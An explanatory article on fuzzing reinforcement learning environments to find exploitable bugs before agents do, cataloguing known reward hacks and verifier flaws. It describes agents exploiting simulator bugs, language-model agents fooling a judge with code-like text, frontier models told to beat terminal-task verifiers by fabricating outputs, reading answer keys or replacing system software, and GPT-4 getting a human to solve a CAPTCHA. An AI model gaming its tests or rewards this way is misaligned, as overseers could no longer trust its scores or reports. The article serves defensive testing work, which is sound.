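# Finding and fixing exploitable bugs in reinforcement learning environments with fuzzing

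## Training environments as programs under test

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a second program called the environment works out what happens and returns a number called the reward, and training adjusts the agent so that its later actions earn more reward. The environment consists of the simulator or game, its rules, and the code that calculates the reward. Like other software, it has bugs, and some let an agent collect reward without doing the task. Fuzzing, a technique from software security, looks for bugs by running a program on large numbers of generated inputs. An environment takes the agent's actions as inputs, so developers can fuzz it before any agent trains in it.

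### Agents, episodes and reward

Research code tends to give every environment the same two entry points. *Gymnasium* (2024) describes a standard software library for environments. The library's "reset" function puts the environment in a starting state and begins an episode, which is one attempt at the task. The "step" function executes a single action and is the only way to move the simulation forward.

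Take an invented game on a grid of five rows and seven columns:

```
S . . # . . T
. . . # . . .
. . . # . . .
. . . # . . .
K . . D . . .
```

The agent starts at S. The designers want it to fetch the key (K), pass through the locked door (D) in the wall and reach the treasure (T). It can step one cell or dash two cells in any of four directions, which makes eight actions. Each action subtracts 1 point, and reaching the treasure adds 10. The episode ends when the agent reaches the treasure or after 30 actions. The shortest intended route takes seven dashes (two down, three right, two up) and scores 3.

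Because of a bug, the game checks that the landing cell of a dash is free but doesn't check the cell in between, so an agent next to the wall can dash through it. Three dashes to the right take the agent from S to T without the key, for a score of 7.

Training sees only the scores. Suppose the agent already chooses between just these two routes, each half of the time. One textbook rule gives each route a preference H and picks routes with probability proportional to e^H. After an episode it updates the route the agent took:

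H ← H + α (R − R̄)(1 − π)

Here R is the score, R̄ is the average score so far, π is the probability of that route and α is a small step size. The other route's preference moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. With an average of 5 and α = 0.1, an episode that goes through the wall scores 2 above average and raises the preference for that route by 0.1 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.1. An episode that takes the intended route scores 2 below average and lowers the preference for that route by 0.1. In both cases the probability of the wall-clipping route rises from 50 percent to about 55 percent, and the next update raises it again.

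Large language models also learn from scored attempts. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the field for the research group Epoch AI, report that the model usually attempts a task such as fixing a bug in a code repository, a grader runs the tests, and the training algorithm uses the scores to update the model's weights. Algorithms such as GRPO compare several attempts at the same task and shift the model toward the ones that did better. If every attempt gets the same score, the model learns nothing. If one of eight attempts passes the tests by a trick and the other seven fail, the model learns the trick. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), an investigation of coding models, makes the general point that training reinforces behavior that satisfies the reward but violates its intent, just as it would reinforce a real solution.

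### Reward flaws and environment flaws

Reward hacking, earning reward in a way the designers did not intend, has two rather different sources.

CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, is the standard example of a badly chosen reward. Most people think the aim is to finish the race, but the game rewards hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that it arrived as they reappeared. The agent kept catching fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20 percent more than human players. The researchers had wrongly assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race; the game itself had not malfunctioned.

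The grid game would have the same problem if its designers gave agents 5 points for every landing on K to encourage them to fetch the key. Without passing through any walls, an agent could reach K in two dashes and then keep stepping off and back on until time ran out. It would earn 75 points for 15 landings and lose 30 for its actions, for a total of 45, compared with 8 for the intended route.

Dashing through the wall is a different failure. The reward is reasonable there, because the designers do want the agent to reach the treasure, and under the rules they had in mind only an agent with the key could get to it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behavior, separates the two cases by whether the repair usually has to change the reward or the environment. Its environment cases include the hide-and-seek agents that surfed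 on boxes by exploiting a quirk in how the simulator applied forces. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) had already divided stories about evolutionary algorithms in much the same way, into "misspecified fitness functions" and "unintended debugging". One of its stories closely resembles the grid game. In the video game NERO, players put up walls so that their evolving robots would learn to go around them, but a little-known bug in the game engine let the robots evolve a wiggle that carried them up the walls and over.

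Environments for language models can also have exploitable bugs. A typical coding task gives the agent an old version of a repository and requires a fix that the project adopted later. If the repository still contains the later commits, as *Coding or Cheating?* describes, the agent can look up the fix.

The two sources can be hard to tell apart. Dharna and colleagues point out that the CoastRunners agent probably wouldn't have circled forever on a course without a lagoon, or with the targets laid out a little differently, so the same reward might have been adequate on another map. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, go further and count the choice of training environment as part of specifying the task. In their view, a simulator bug matters because it breaks an assumption about the world that the designer may never have stated. Grading code is the hardest to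 classify. Lehman and colleagues describe how GenProg, an evolutionary system for repairing programs, was given a faulty sorting routine to fix. The tests measured whether the numbers in the output were in order, and GenProg made the routine return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. This can correctly be described as either a poor measure of sorting or a missing check in the test program.

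It makes sense to fuzz the verifier, the program that decides whether an output earns reward, as part of the environment, because it is code and its author may have missed some cases. Fuzzing can't choose a better reward, though. A fuzzer might well find the CoastRunners lagoon and report a high score with no finish, but the designers would still have to decide what to reward instead.

### How fuzzing works

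*The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) traces the word "fuzzing" to 1990, when Miller and colleagues used "fuzz" for a program that sent streams of random characters to other programs. The paper defines fuzzing more broadly, as running a program on inputs from a space that extends beyond the program's expected inputs. The inputs need not be random. Every fuzzer also needs an oracle, a procedure that decides whether a run has broken some rule. For the early fuzzers, the only rule was that the program must not crash.

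A black-box fuzzer uses only a program's inputs and outputs. On the grid game, it would generate 30 random actions, play them, check the result and start again. This takes little compute and is often enough to find shallow bugs. For example, an episode of uniformly random actions has a 1 in 512 (8 × 8 × 8) chance of opening with the three dashes to the right.

Random inputs rarely trigger a bug that requires several conditions to hold at once. If a program fails only when its input begins with four particular bytes, a random input has a one in 256⁴ (about 4.3 billion) chance of triggering the failure. But if the program checks the bytes one at a time and the fuzzer can detect how many checks each input passes, it can save any input that passes one more check and mutate that input next. If each mutation sets a random one of the four bytes to a random value, finding the next correct byte takes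 about 1,024 tries on average, and finding all four takes about 4,100.

Coverage-guided fuzzing, the best-known grey-box method, rests on that saving. The developer first adds instrumentation, small pieces of code that record which branches a run passes through. AFL++'s *The afl-fuzz approach*, the documentation of a popular open-source fuzzer, describes a loop that comes down to four steps:

1. Choose a saved input from the queue.
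2. Mutate it, for example by flipping bits, overwriting numbers or splicing in part of another input.
3. Run the program on the result.
4. If the run reached something new, add the mutated input to the queue, and in any case go back to step 1.

AFL++ also trims each saved input to the shortest form that produces the same behavior, and occasionally drops inputs that newer ones have made redundant. The user supplies the first few inputs, and the queue grows from them.

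White-box fuzzing generates inputs by analyzing the program's logic. In its usual form, symbolic execution, the tool runs the program once, collects the conditions that determined the run's path, reverses one of them and asks a constraint solver for an input that satisfies the new set. On the grid game, the tool could ask for actions that put the agent on T while it holds no key, and three dashes to the right would be a valid answer. Manès and colleagues note that the overhead is typically much higher than for black-box fuzzing. The solver's task is easy for a grid with a few rules but probably not for a physics engine that computes contacts between moving bodies in floating-point arithmetic.

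Coverage guidance has a weakness that shows up even in this small game. A dash across open floor and a dash through the wall run exactly the same lines of code, so a fuzzer that counts branches records nothing new when the agent goes through the wall. The game's state does change, because the agent is now on the far side without a key, which is the reason to use coverage signals that track states as well as code.

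### The correspondence

| Fuzzing ordinary software | Fuzzing a training environment | In the grid game |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Action sequence | Dash right three times |
| Program | Environment, including the code that gives reward | The map, the rules of movement and the scoring |
| Crash | Unearned reward | 10 points for T without the key |
| Saved inputs | Saved states | The agent in the top row, column 5, with no key |
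| Patch | Environment fix | Check both cells before a dash |

The fourth row covers two techniques. If the simulator can copy its complete state, the fuzzer stores the copy and continues from it. If not, the fuzzer has to store the actions that led to that state and replay them after a reset, which works only when the same actions always produce the same result. In this game, the agent can occupy 31 cells, with or without the key, so there are at most 62 states (ignoring the clock) and 496 state-action pairs. A fuzzer that saves states could easily try them all, but this is seldom possible in the environments people train in.

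The fix in the last row also changes the task, so scores from before and after it are not comparable. The convention in *Gymnasium* is to raise an environment's version number whenever a change alters its behavior.

Fuzzing research in reinforcement learning has mostly tested trained agents rather than environments. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five fuzzers and plain random testing on three simulated tasks. In this work, the program under test is a trained agent, the input is a starting situation, and a "crash" means that the agent fails, such as when an underpowered car does not get up its hill within 200 steps or a two-legged robot falls over within 300. Because some starting situations may be impossible for any agent, Kang and colleagues counted a failure only if a second, independently trained agent succeeded from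 the same start. Testing the environment instead requires no trained agent, and the tester looks for suspicious successes rather than failures. Random testing did better than many of the purpose-built methods, particularly on simple tasks. This probably holds for environments too, so a more complex search should be shown to beat random play before anyone adopts it.

*Deep Reinforcement Fuzzing* (2018) draws the same parallel but uses reinforcement learning to guide fuzzing. The fuzzer is an agent that learns which mutation to apply to a given input and is rewarded for useful results. It could outperform a baseline that chose mutations at random.

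### Where the correspondence strains

An exploit doesn't crash the environment. AFL++ files an input under "crashes" when it makes the program receive a fatal signal from the operating system, but in the grid game the three dashes end in a normal return and 10 points. To flag the run, somebody has to write a rule that it breaks, such as "no agent reaches T without having held K". The definition of an oracle in Manès and colleagues allows this, since the rule can concern anything observable in a run. Coming up with the rule is difficult, because designers who had thought of agents dashing through walls would have fixed the dash. A rule can also be too narrow. An agent that fetches the key and then goes through the wall satisfies the rule about K, and only a rule about walls would catch it.

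How much a flaw matters depends on the reward. A memory error is a fault whatever the program is for, but the gap in the wall is dangerous only because there is treasure behind it. Suppose the designers give 5 points for the key, once per episode. The intended route now scores 8 and the three dashes still score 7, so the best available policy fetches the key even though the bug is still there. With a bonus of 4, the two routes would tie. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports similar unevenness in games with deliberately planted flaws. Some logic bugs clearly raised language models' win rates, while others had weak or inconsistent effects because the bug was hard to turn into a win or the models did not see how to do so.

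An agent can learn to exploit a flaw even when that arithmetic shows that the exploit isn't the best policy. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), which describes a teaching tool, uses a small grid world where an edit to the reward makes falling into a pit earn points. Falling into the pit is the best policy when it earns more than 7.774 points, and at 20 points the learning algorithm found that policy in all ten runs. At 5 points the best policy avoids the pit, but the agent still learned to head for it because it had settled on that shortcut before learning anything better. The same could easily happen in the invented game, where an untrained agent acting at random has one chance in 512 of opening with the three dashes and about one in 700,000 of opening with a shortest intended route.

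The agent also searches the environment. If a random episode hits an exploit with probability p, the chance of at least one hit in N episodes is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For the three dashes, that is 98 percent after 2,000 episodes. For an exploit with one chance in a million, it is still nearly 10 percent after 100,000. p also rises during training, because each rewarded hit makes the next more likely. This differs from ordinary software, where a user who hits a crash doesn't usually try to repeat it. Lehman and colleagues describe evolution amplifying small errors in simulated physics in this way. Krakovna and colleagues expect the problem to grow as algorithms improve, since a very good one may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss. The fuzzer therefore needs to find exploits before the agent does, and it matters how much it has left unseen when it stops. Statistical tools such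 as Good–Turing estimation can approximate that amount.

Recent experience suggests that the agent in training is hard to beat at finding flaws in its environment. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a language model to work in teams of agents across 147 environments. They treated the environments as part of the system under test, auditing them before training and then continuing to audit from the agents' recorded attempts. Over the run they merged 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories. Their first lesson is that "the policy is the most thorough auditor", where the policy is the model in training. Its attempts revealed many classes of flaw before anyone saw them in code review. However, this compares the model with people reading source code, and a fuzzer that plays the environment millions of times would have been a stronger competitor.

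## Where to look first: flaws that agents have exploited

The flaws that agents have already exploited are a good place for a fuzzer with a limited budget to start. For testing, it is useful to sort them by mechanism, meaning the piece of code or physics that failed, because a new environment may well contain the same piece. Published collections mostly sort them by the kind of surprise they gave the researchers, which is less useful for this purpose. The cases below fall under seven mechanisms.

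### Numerical integration and time steps

A simulator computes motion in small jumps of time and doesn't check what happens between them. Lehman and colleagues describe soft-bodied creatures that Cheney and colleagues evolved to move across the ground. To save computation, the simulator used long time steps for creatures with few cells and shorter ones for larger creatures, which it estimated to be less stable. Evolution produced creatures with only a few cells. During the long steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision and pushed them back up. These corrections made the creatures vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

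The long time step helped the creatures because it let them gain energy from hitting the ground. A cell falling at speed v moves a distance vΔt in one step of length Δt, so it can be that deep in the ground when the simulator first detects contact. If the simulator pushes back like a spring of stiffness k, the cell gains up to ½k(vΔt)² of energy that has no source in the simulated world, and doubling the time step quadruples this limit. The researchers increased the damping on ground contact, raised the minimum size of a creature and changed how the simulator calculated the time step so that cells sank less deeply into the ground.

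Karl Sims ran into a related problem in the 1990s, when his swimming creatures reached unrealistic speeds by quickly twitching small body parts. His simulator used a simple Euler method, which treats speed and force as constant during each time step Δt. When a part oscillates like a weight on a spring, with angular frequency ω, the simplest version of that method multiplies its energy by 1 + (ωΔt)² at every step. If ωΔt is 0.01, the energy grows by 1 percent over 100 steps. If the part oscillates ten times as fast, the energy grows 2.7-fold over the same 100 steps.

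Numbers can also become too large to store. In 1997 Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier. An enormous braking force overflowed the calculation and came out as zero, which earned a perfect score for a gentle landing. Feldt had expected the problem to take many generations, so near-perfect solutions that appeared almost at once made him suspicious. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the simulator.

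### Contact and actuation

The hide-and-seek agents that surfed on boxes needed far longer to find their exploit. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams in MuJoCo, a physics engine. Hiders score when no seeker can see them, and seekers score when they can see a hider. Both teams can grab objects and lock them in place. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. The seekers learned to climb in using ramps, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area. The researchers expected the contest to end there, but after 380 million episodes the seekers began to bring a box to a locked ramp, step from the ramp onto the box and ride it to the shelter.

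Agents could surf because the action for moving applies a force to the agent's body whether or not the agent is touching the ground. If the agent is holding the box beneath it, the box moves too. Real people can only move forward by pushing something else backward, and the simulator left out that reaction. Baker and colleagues plotted how far the agents moved boxes during play, but this measure rose only slightly when surfing began. They treated surfing as one of six stages of strategy, and it stopped because the hiders learned to lock every box before building.

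The hiders also found an exploit. The researchers, quoted by Dharna and colleagues, explain that hiders pushed ramps into a corner of the play area at just the right angle, until the ramps passed through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Simulated walls often resist overlap with a limited force, so a body pressed hard at certain angles can slip through.

At 240 steps per episode, 380 million episodes come to about 91 billion steps. A fuzzer should need far fewer, because most of that training went into learning to play against opponents who already built shelters and locked ramps. If the fuzzer starts from a saved state in which an agent is standing on a box, it can expose the flaw with a single step that combines grabbing and moving.

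### Boundaries and fallback code

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a benchmark in which each agent controls one unit in a small battle. Its designers at first rewarded agents for reducing the enemy's hit points or shields. Some enemy units regenerate their shields, and Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, told Dharna and colleagues that agents learned to let the shields recover in order to damage them again. The designers patched this reward flaw.

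The agents then found a flaw in the environment. In experiments without such intermediate rewards, the researchers saw the reward going up and assumed that the teams were learning to fight. When they looked at the behavior, they found that the units had run outside the area where the agents controlled them. There, StarCraft II's built-in AI took over and fought rather well. The researchers could not have detected this from the reward curve alone, because it rose as it would have if the agents had learned the task. The designers changed the boundary logic so that the built-in AI could no longer take control of the units.

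Agents also exploit missing boundaries. Early versions of hide-and-seek had an endless floor, and hiders picked up a wall and ran backward behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the floor with walls and added a penalty of 10 points for going too far outside an 18-meter square. Hiders later exploited a weakness in this new barrier to squeeze ramps out of the play area, so the repair created another place to look for flaws.

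A university competition in 1997 used a version of tic-tac-toe with an infinite board. Lehman and colleagues report that one evolved player won many games by choosing squares extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include the move, ran out of memory and forfeited.

### Game logic

In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained neural networks to play eight Atari games with an evolution strategy. In each round, the algorithm made 798 randomly altered copies of a network, played a game with each and combined the 50 best into the next network. In Q\*bert, a game about hopping between platforms, one network completed the first level and then jumped around seemingly at random. Instead of moving on to the second level, the game made the platforms blink and raised the score to almost 1 million. The previous best for such algorithms was around 24,000,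 according to Lehman and colleagues. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain the bug, and neither paper reports a fix.

The same network often failed to trigger the bug. The researchers evaluated it 30 times, each after a random delay of up to 30 idle actions, and 22 runs ended with a low score. The average was 263,242 with a standard deviation of 433,050, roughly what eight scores near a million and 22 low ones would give. A tester who sees a standard deviation larger than the average should look at the individual runs.

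The networks found another exploit in Q\*bert, which the two papers explain differently. The agent lures an enemy into jumping off the platforms with it, collects the points for killing the enemy and repeats the trick. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the agent loses a life but scores enough to earn a new one, which would mean that the game works as designed and its score is a poor reward. Lehman and colleagues, who include Chrabaszcz and Hutter, attribute the exploit to a known bug that keeps the game from counting the death.

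### Learned simulators

Some environments are neural networks trained to imitate another environment. *World Models* (2018), by Ha and Schmidhuber, describes one for the video game Doom. They recorded random play, trained one network to compress each frame and another to predict what came next, and trained a small controller entirely in the predicted game. The player's task was to survive as long as possible while monsters shot fireballs.

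In early experiments the controller found a way of moving that kept the monsters from shooting at all during some episodes. If a fireball began to form, the controller could move in a way that extinguished it, although nothing in Doom works like that. The controller had access to the predictor's internal state, and it could steer the predictor into situations that were unlike the recordings and where its predictions were wrong.

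Ha and Schmidhuber had no single faulty line of code to patch, so they raised the predictor's "temperature" to 1.15, which made its predictions more random and therefore harder to steer. The best controller then survived for an average of 959 steps in the learned game and 1,092 in the real one. A much higher score in the learned game than in the real one would have been a sign of exploitation. Testing such an environment properly requires either the original environment or recordings that weren't used to train the predictor.

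### Physical surroundings

When the agent is a physical device, its environment includes the room around it. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell evolved an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, on a board of programmable switches. They deliberately left out capacitors, which usually set the timing. The score rewarded any output signal, even noise, and then a steady frequency of 25 kilohertz.

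One evolved circuit earned a near-perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed its frequency jumping about. The circuit was a radio receiver that used the tracks on the circuit board as an antenna and amplified signals from nearby computers. The scoring program sampled only 2 milliseconds of output, or 50 cycles at the target frequency, and some of the radio signals held steady for that long. A longer sample would probably have exposed this circuit. Moving the board to another room is a more general test, because it also catches circuits like one Adrian Thompson evolved, which worked only at the temperature of his laboratory.

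Developers can also fix an exploit by removing the actions it depends on. A controller for an experimental fusion reactor stabilized the plasma with magnetic coils intended for another purpose. This put heavy strain on the machine, so the researchers removed those coils from the controller's actions and retrained it. Fuzzing is of limited use in a physical experiment like this one, because testers can't save and restore its state and every trial takes real time.

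### Verifiers

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes an exploit against a verifier that relied partly on a language model. The benchmark gives agents tasks in a simulated smartphone with apps such as email, messages and a calendar. The verifier checks every state-changing action against a reference solution. Identifiers must match exactly, and a language model judges whether free text, such as the body of an email, is close enough.

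When the researchers used this verifier as the reward in training, the agent learned to fill its answers with strings that resembled increasingly complex code. These strings led the judge to accept answers it should have rejected. This happened on search tasks, where the only action to check is the final message to the user, so the reward depended almost entirely on the judge. The researchers added the same check on answer style to every task and found that it prevented further hacking.

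The Gaia2 verifier agrees with human labels on 98 percent of 450 test trajectories (records of single attempts). This is more reassuring for evaluation than for training, because training searches for the rare inputs that such a sample is likely to miss.

Other language-model judges have failed in similar ways. Dharna and colleagues describe a system in which one model wrote programming puzzles and another labeled the skills each puzzle required. The first model began adding comments describing trivial code as requiring impressive skills, and the second model copied those descriptions into its labels. The researchers solved this by hiding the comments from the second model.

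Ordinary grading code fails too, often because it shares files with the programs it grades. In another experiment with GenProg, the program-repair system that once returned an empty list, the tests compared each program's output with target files. One program deleted those files, and with nothing left to compare against, the tests gave every program in the population a perfect score.

A verifier may also read the wrong part of the game's state. In the dungeon game NetHack, researchers rewarded agents for reaching a character called the Oracle, several levels down. The reward code checked whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the agent. One agent stayed on the first level, where it ate a mold that causes hallucinations. Every monster then changed its appearance at random, and the agent waited until one of them looked like the Oracle. Its 40 percent success rate seemed unprecedented until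 the researchers examined the runs.

### How common verifier flaws are

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measures how common exploitable flaws are in 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks of terminal work, in which an agent types commands to do things like configure a server or train a model. The researchers gave each task to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 and told them to look for a way past the verifier without solving the task. The models could not read the verifier's code. A language-model judge classified 3,632 of the 4,848 passing attempts (75 percent) as hacks. These hacks affected 409 environments, or 22 percent of the tasks. The researchers checked the first 49 affected environments by hand and found no false positives.

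Two earlier papers from overlapping teams report the same number of hacks but fewer environments. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) counts 331 environments, and *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) counts 323, or 16 percent of 1,968 tasks. The two task totals differ because 108 tasks appear in more than one benchmark and 1,968 includes them twice.

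The environment counts are harder to reconcile. Zhong et al. and Zeng et al. both report 238 environments with hacks in SETA, the largest of the five benchmarks, but their totals for the other four are 85 and 171, respectively. The gap is widest for Terminal-Bench 2.0, where they report 13 and 47 of 89 environments. Since both report the same number of hacks, the difference probably comes from how the researchers confirmed hacks or matched them to environments. With duplicates removed, between 17 and 22 percent of environments have hacks.

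This is the share of verifiers that a model beat when told to try. Agents in ordinary training don't get that instruction and may never find some of the exploits. But the attackers had limited attempts and couldn't see the code, so they must have missed some flaws. In the hardening experiments by Zeng and colleagues, newer models that could read the verifier beat at least 95 percent of 102 Terminal Bench tasks before any repair.

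An audit that uses a single model as the attacker could also give quite different results depending on the model. In the final round of attacks described by Bercovich and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task legitimately in 1,027 of 2,462 attempts despite its instructions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 38 of 2,163.

Bercovich and colleagues also labeled each hack, sometimes with several labels:

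| Label | Hacks | Share of 3,632 |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests but contains no real logic | 2,243 | 62% |
| Fabricates the expected output | 1,071 | 29% |
| Meets the letter of the task and not its intent | 849 | 23% |
| Reads the verifier or an answer key | 529 | 15% |
| Replaces or alters system software | 428 | 12% |

These are the five most frequent of eleven labels. They mostly describe what the agent did, but a tester also needs to know which flaw in the verifier allowed it. One SETA task requires a virtual display with three resolutions. The models passed it with imitation software packages, with a dummy process, and with a stand-in for the program that reports the resolutions. All three worked because the verifier relied on information from a machine that the agent controlled. In another task, the verifier searched a configuration file for a setting instead of checking the system's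 behavior, so the agent passed by writing the setting in a comment, where it had no effect.

### What a catalogue entry should hold

A story about surfing agents is memorable, but nobody can rerun it. An entry that a tester can use needs to be closer to a bug report. For the wall in the grid game it could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Environment and version | Grid game, version 1 |
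| Starting state | Agent at S, no key |
| Shortest reproducing input | Dash right three times |
| Mechanism | A dash checks the landing cell but not the cell in between |
| Reward gained | 7, compared with 3 for the intended route |
| How someone noticed | The agent reached T without having held K |
| Fix | Check both cells (version 2) |

The version matters because environments change. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), which plants known flaws in tasks so researchers can measure how often agents exploit them, uses release 2.1 of Terminal-Bench. For that release, Terminal-Bench's maintainers revised 28 of the 89 tasks after a community review, so an exploit recorded against release 2.0 may no longer work.

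The input should be a recorded sequence of actions rather than a trained agent. The Q\*bert network hit the bug in only eight of 30 runs, but replaying the actions from one of those runs from the same starting state should reproduce it every time if the emulator is deterministic. Trimming the recording also helps locate the fault. In the grid game, two dashes are enough to put the agent on the wrong side of the wall, and the third only collects the treasure.

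"Reward gained" means little without the intended solution's score for comparison. The mechanism deserves the most care because it carries over to other environments. If the mechanism is unknown, as with the blinking platforms in Q\*bert, the entry should list it as unknown. The two explanations of the other Q\*bert exploit show how easily a plausible guess gets recorded.

The line on how someone noticed is my addition to the usual bug report fields.

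A record of how each flaw was noticed suggests what to monitor in the next environment. Feldt and the GenProg researchers noticed scores that were too good too soon. The StarCraft researchers had to watch the units, and Bird and Layzell needed a second instrument.

### Existing collections

No existing collection holds all of this. Besides the two sets of anecdotes from 2018 and 2026, there is Victoria Krakovna's public list of specification gaming examples, which had around 60 entries in 2020. Krakovna also co-authored the 2026 set. Unlike these collections, Terminal Wrench, the dataset that Bercovich and colleagues released, contains the environments themselves.

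| Collection | Size | Selection | Contents of an entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman and colleagues | 32 anecdotes | Chosen from 90 submissions | Prose, sometimes a video, often the fix |
| Dharna and colleagues | 26 anecdotes | Curated, 16 of them newly documented | Prose with researchers' own accounts, often the fix |
| Krakovna's list | About 60 in 2020 | Earlier lists and contributions | Short description and source |
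| Bercovich and colleagues | 331 tasks, 3,632 hacks | Attacks on 1,860 tasks | Original task and full records of the attempts |

The anecdotes are the best source for mechanisms and often describe what was changed in response, but they rarely include anything a tester could run. Terminal Wrench does, but its recorded hacks are complete attempts, so someone would still have to trim them and work out the mechanism. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), which uses the dataset to test monitors, lists up to four groups of attempts for each task: hacks, the same hacks with explicit talk of hacking edited out, failed or legitimate attempts by the attacker, and honest solutions by an agent that nobody had told to cheat. The honest solutions are useful for checking that a repair still lets real work pass.

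*RH-Detect* (2026) merges nine datasets of reward hacking into a benchmark with 72,384 rows. One of the datasets has labels for 54 subcategories. The benchmark is built for training and testing detectors, so much of it is text to classify, with no environment to repair.

The collections also overlap, so several entries may describe the same incident. Lehman, Clune and Krakovna all worked on the 2026 anecdotes, and cases such as CoastRunners circulate widely.

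### How far old flaws predict new ones

Each mechanism suggests something to look for in an unfamiliar environment and a cheap first test:

| Mechanism | Warning sign | First test |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical integration | The agent can influence the time step or move very fast | Repeat the same actions with half the time step |
| Contact and actuation | Agents can hold objects or push off from nothing | Start on top of each object; press objects into corners |
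| Boundaries and fallback code | Other code takes over outside some area | Leave in every direction; use extreme coordinates |
| Game logic | The same event can score repeatedly | Finish levels in unusual orders and with short delays |
| Learned simulators | The training recordings cover only a narrow range of play | Compare scores with the original system |
| Physical surroundings | The hardware can pick up outside signals | Change the room and measure for longer |
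| Verifiers | The agent controls files, software or text that the verifier relies on | Submit empty, malformed and very long outputs |

There is decent evidence that agents exploit the same kinds of flaws in different environments. Sims's creatures exploited integration and collision errors in the 1990s, and later creatures and the hide-and-seek agents exploited similar errors in other simulators. A humanoid learned to travel without using its feet, as a six-legged robot had done years before. Zhong and colleagues saw similar exploits, such as reading answers from unprotected files and replacing system programs, across different terminal tasks and benchmarks.

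As a rough test, three of the six cases that Dharna and colleagues list under environmental weaknesses have a close precedent in the 2018 collection, namely hide-and-seek, the humanoid and the radio. The other three are the StarCraft handover, the learned version of Doom and a case in which GPT-4 got a human to solve a CAPTCHA for it. The sample is small and untidy, and the radio case is older than the collection, but it seems believable that about half of such cases would have a close precedent there. Those without one mostly involve components that earlier environments lacked, such as a learned simulator or a person who can be hired online.

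These collections are a better guide to how exploits work than to how often each kind occurs. An exploit is included only if someone notices it, understands it and thinks it worth reporting. Lehman and colleagues call their selection a "greatest hits" collection. A robot that somersaults when it should jump is far more likely to be included than a grading script that gives a few wrong answers full marks.

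A collection of anecdotes could mislead readers about where exploitable flaws are most common. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 of 100 physics simulators have an exploitable flaw and half of those flaws become anecdotes. Suppose also that 30 of 100 language-model judges have one, but only a tenth of those flaws become anecdotes. The collection will contain five anecdotes about simulators and three about judges, although judges are three times as likely to have a flaw.

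The terminal audit avoids this bias because the researchers attacked every task and reported how many they could not exploit. But it covers only one kind of environment, and there is no comparable figure for physics engines or game rules. Stronger agents can also reveal flaws in environments that seemed sound. For example, earlier algorithms had trained on the NetHack task without discovering the hallucination trick.

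It therefore makes sense to use the catalogue to decide what to search first, but not to limit the search to what it covers. Verifiers should usually come first, since they are the only part with a measured failure rate and most take little compute to run. Parts of the environment that the catalogue doesn't cover should also get a share of the budget, because nobody has recorded how they fail. For games, speedrunners' glitch records may fill some of these gaps, since players compile them by deliberately searching for bugs.

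## What human glitch hunters do and what carries over

Speedrunners compete to finish video games as quickly as possible, and many use bugs to skip parts of the game. Players call the search for these bugs glitch hunting. For some games, public records of glitch hunting go back about twenty years, with named finders and dated results. These are probably the best records of how long an exploit can stay hidden from people looking for it.

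Most speedrunners play in real time with a controller. The makers of tool-assisted speedruns run the game in an emulator, a program that imitates the console. They pause after every frame (about a sixtieth of a second), choose the next button presses, and return to a saved state whenever they want to try something else. They publish the button presses as a file that anyone with the same game and emulator can replay.

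### Working methods

| Hunters' practice | Testing equivalent | Use in a training environment |
|---|---|---|
| Load a saved state and try again | Snapshots | Start from a rare state without replaying the episode |
| Choose buttons frame by frame | Fine-grained actions | Vary a single action or its exact timing |
| Watch values in the game's memory | State feedback | Follow positions, timers and flags that the agent may never see |
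| Disassemble the game and read its code | White-box analysis | Look for missing checks in the source |
| Share a file of inputs | Regression case | Replay the exploit after each change |
| Check each other's runs | Independent reproduction | Have a second person replay the exploit on a clean copy |

A Nintendo Entertainment System (NES) controller has eight buttons, which allow 256 combinations per frame and 256^60 possible inputs for one second of play. That is too many to try, so hunters look for the few quantities that the game's code depends on. In *How to find glitches/bugs*, a discussion on the tool-assisted speedrunning site TASVideos, an emulator developer uses collisions as an example. If a character can bump into an object anywhere within four pixels, and the game divides each pixel into 256 parts, a tester can try all 1,024 cases.

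Other participants try combinations of events that developers are unlikely to have tested. In Winx Club, a PlayStation 2 game, opening the menu just as the character reaches a room transition disables every trigger in the area, so the player can leave the map. Another tip is to revisit minor glitches. In the Japanese version of Final Fantasy III, changing equipment during a battle can put the old item in the wrong part of the inventory. This seemed harmless until the player pirohiko used it to change the characters' classes and teleport around the world map.

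Luck also matters. One participant lists eight games in which they found glitches by accident, twice while trying to take a turn faster. Players who try to save a few frames put a game into situations that casual play rarely produces, and agents do much the same when training pushes them toward a higher score.

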